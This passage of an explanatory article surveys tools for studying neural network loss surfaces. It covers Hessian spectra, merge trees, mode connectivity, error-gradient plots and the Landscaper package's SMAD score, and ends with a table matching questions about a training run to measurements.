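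A spectrum describes only one point on the surface, and it is least accurate near zero, where we most need accuracy to tell whether a valley floor is level or slopes slightly down. It also depends on the data used to measure the error. Granziol and Juarev estimated a spectrum for a 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI using only ten products, and found very large negative eigenvalues. They measured the error on short passages from a public text collection without knowing what the model had trained on, so the result is weak evidence about the point where its training ended.

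### Trees of minima and passes

Curvature can't show how separate minima are arranged. Suppose a surface has three minima, A, B and C, with errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The lowest pass between A and B has an error of 0.5, and the lowest between B and C has an error of 0.9. We can raise a threshold from zero and track the separate regions where the error is below it.

| Threshold | What happens | Separate regions |
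|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A appears | A |
| 0.2 | C appears | A and C |
| 0.3 | B appears | A, B and C |
| 0.5 | A and B join | A with B, and C |
| 0.9 | C joins the others | One region |

In a tree diagram, each minimum is the tip of a branch, and branches meet at the height of the pass between them. The barrier is the height of that meeting point minus the height of the starting minimum. It is 0.2 from B to A and 0.4 from A to B. From A to C it is 0.8, even though the route passes through B.

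*Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) uses this construction, called a merge tree, to compare error surfaces. When two regions join, the one with the higher minimum counts as ending there, and its persistence is the height from its minimum to the point where they join. B has a persistence of 0.2 and C has 0.7, so B is the shallower dip.

A disconnectivity graph is almost the same, but it joins branches only at a chosen set of thresholds. *Minima Hopping Guided Path Search* (2014), a paper on chemical reactions, credits the idea to Becker and Karplus and warns that the choice of thresholds can strongly affect the picture. With thresholds at 0.4 and 1.0, all three branches in the example would meet at 1.0, which would hide that A and B are much less separated than B and C.

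Finding the minima and passes is the hard part. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* describes stretching a chain of points between two known minima, refining the highest points to locate saddles, and running downhill from both sides of each saddle to see which minima it connects. In the resulting graphs, extra hidden units added many minima with almost equal errors. The paper also describes earlier work on handwritten digits in which the minima formed a single funnel, with low barriers on the way down to the best one.

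A tree's accuracy depends on the list of passes used to build it. If we later found a pass between A and C at 0.7, C would join at that height and the pass at 0.9 would disappear from the tree. A nearly complete search is practical only for very small networks. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) adds that merging minima at the lowest barrier can hide real structure among the higher ones. The tree also doesn't show how far apart the minima are or how often training reaches them.

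### Low-error paths between solutions

For larger networks, we can ask the narrower question of whether a path of low error connects two particular solutions. Researchers call this property mode connectivity. On the two-weight surface, $v = 4$, $w = 0.25$ and $v = 0.25$, $w = 4$ are both solutions, but the error reaches 12.4 on the straight line between them. Bending the line through the point (1, 1) lowers the highest error to 0.32, and two more bends, at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), lower it to 0.016. The two solutions therefore lie in the same valley, even though the straight line between them crosses a ridge.

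In a real network we don't know where to put the bends. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) finds them with a method from chemistry, the nudged elastic band:

1. Place a chain of points on the line between the two solutions.
2. Move each point downhill, using only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the chain.
3. Pull neighbouring points together or apart along the chain, as if springs joined them, to keep the spacing even.
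4. Repeat until the chain settles, adding points where the error between them is still too high.

According to the paper, the error of a ReLU network is continuous even where its slope jumps. A path can therefore cross any number of folds without a sudden rise in error.

Later methods connect more kinds of network. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) moves one solution towards the other a few layers at a time, with some training after each move to bring the error back down. It also rescales the weights, because moving between solutions can shrink them, which makes them harder to train. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either vector.

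Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended this method to a model that generates pictures of flowers and a small model that matches photographs with captions. For each model, they connected one pair of independently trained solutions, although several layers only came close to the target weights. The search failed when they moved all the layers at once or used stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, so a failed search is poor evidence of a real barrier.

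*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports ten successful searches for low-error paths between pairs of small models that had learned addition modulo 97. In the reported example, the error stayed below 0.0015 along the whole path, and results varied little between repeats. The paper conjectures that all solutions below this error form one connected region. Ten pairs make that plausible, but a small, isolated group of solutions could easily be missing from the sample.

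We can remove some ridges without bending the path between two solutions. For example, an exclusive-or solution and its copy with swapped hidden units coincide once we relabel the copy's units. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight lines between independently trained networks usually cross a barrier in the raw weights, but often don't once we account for such symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for more kinds of symmetry than swaps. They found straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained image-recognition transformers, and between copies of the language model GPT-2.

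An error surface can be hard to descend in places even when its solutions are connected. Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020), in *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, associate connectivity with overparameterised networks and note that small networks can have many isolated minima. Gamst and Walker used the elastic band method to join a bad minimum of their small ReLU network to the global one. The path was nearly flat and slightly bumpy until it dropped sharply close to the global minimum. The barriers were low, but gradient descent would have had almost no slope to follow.

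### Error against gradient size

The methods described so far start from trained solutions. For exclusive-or, Bosman and colleagues instead sampled points along many walks across the surface and made error-gradient plots, in which the height of each point is the length of the gradient there. This height approaches zero near critical points.

The cloud's height also reflects how steep the valleys are. In a bowl with curvature $\kappa$ and a lowest error of zero, the gradient along that direction is

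$$\lVert\nabla E\rVert = \sqrt{2\kappa E}$$

At an error of 0.5, the gradient is 1 if the curvature is 1 and 4 if the curvature is 16. A wide valley and a narrow one can therefore form two separate bands in the plot.

Bosman and colleagues saw two such clusters for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Points in the steep cluster generally had higher errors on new images. As the hidden layers became wider, the clusters overlapped more, and for walks from the larger starting range they merged into a single cluster whose lowest error was zero. This fits their finding that wider networks have fewer distinct error levels on the exclusive-or problem.

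A plot of gradient size can miss V-shaped minima on folds, because the gradient there never shrinks to zero. On a long plateau, the plotted points lie close to zero even if there is no minimum nearby.

### Landscaper

Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, combine several of these tools in one software package. It uses PyHessian to find the Hessian's leading eigenvectors, computes the error on a grid along two to five of them, and builds a merge tree from the grid. It then summarises the tree in one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD):

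$$\text{SMAD} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{p_i}{R}\cdot\frac{w_i}{K}$$

$S$ is the number of minima on the grid, $p_i$ is the climb from minimum $i$ to the pass where its branch first joins another, and $w_i$ is the number of grid points in its basin. $R$ is the range of errors on the grid, and $K$ is the total number of grid points. In the three-minimum example, the climbs from A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. If their basins hold 50%, 20% and 30% of the points and the errors range from 0.1 to 1.1, SMAD is 0.15.

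A lower SMAD doesn't always mean a smoother surface, although Chen and colleagues interpret it that way. The basins' shares add up to at most 1, so SMAD can't exceed 1 divided by the number of minima. A grid with 1,000 deep minima would score no more than 0.001, far below the score of the example with three minima.

The most interesting result comes from MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained from different random starts. Between training steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one run, the measurements moved in opposite directions:

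| Measurement | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 5.5 | 24.1 |
| Sum of all curvatures | 534 | 5,413 |
| SMAD | 0.107 | 0.065 |

The surface became much steeper around the weights, while the slice changed from an irregular surface to a more unified basin. From curvature alone, the surface would have seemed only to be getting worse. But this is one interval in one run, on a grid of only 11 by 11 points. The two slices also probably lie in different planes, because each step has its own eigenvectors.

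For image-recognition networks, SMAD was lower with skip connections than without them, by a factor of about 40 on average, but this factor is very uncertain because the values without skip connections varied so much between runs. In another test, SMAD was 0.130 for a well-trained network, 0.234 for an undertrained one and 0.294 for an overfitted one.

Chen and colleagues also studied networks that predict the outcome of chemical reactions. Some basins that looked separate in a slice along three eigenvectors were part of one valley when the slice included five, so the barriers between them appeared only because the smaller slice left out directions. Any barriers that remain with five directions might disappear with a sixth.

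Across six versions of these networks, SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error on a separate set of experiments. The ordinary error on the original test data did almost as well, at about 0.90 when calculated from the paper's rounded figures. Adding SMAD to the ordinary error improved numerical predictions, but six networks are too few to establish that it helps.

Chen and colleagues compared how well two kinds of network, SchNet and DimeNet++, predicted ten properties of molecules. SMAD had no significant relation to the difference in accuracy, but a simpler measure, the sum of the curvatures, had a correlation of −0.77. Subtracting DimeNet++'s values from SchNet's in their table reproduces this figure, which seems to show that the network with relatively higher curvature tended to have the relatively lower error. Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that lower curvature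 goes with better predictions. The ten errors are also in different units, so the gaps are hard to compare.

The time needed to compute the grid limits how many directions this approach can cover. On one graphics processor, a grid took 73 seconds along two directions and 927 seconds along three. If each further direction also multiplied the time by about 13, a grid along five directions would take around 42 hours.

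### Which measurement to use

It makes sense to start with the measurement that takes the least compute and is still enough to answer the question. A Hessian product in the table takes about as much compute as two gradient computations.

| Question about a training run | Cheapest useful measurement | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Are any ReLU units dead? | Count the units that are off for every training sample | One pass through the data |
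| The training curve is level. Is the slope really small, or do the steps cancel out? | Length of the gradient on all the training data | One gradient |
| Is the learning rate close to the stability limit? | Largest curvature, allowing for the optimiser's rescaling | Tens of Hessian products |
| Is there a way down that random slices miss? | Most negative curvature, then a slice along its eigenvector | Tens to hundreds of Hessian products |
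| How many directions are steep, flat or downward? | Lanczos spectrum | Hundreds of Hessian products and a lot of memory |
| Do two solutions lie in the same valley? | Straight line between them after matching their hidden units, then a path search if a ridge remains | Dozens of error evaluations for the line, repeated training for the path |
| At which errors might training get stuck? | Error-gradient plot | Many short walks |
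| How high are the barriers between all the minima? | Disconnectivity graph | Very many searches, practical only for small networks |
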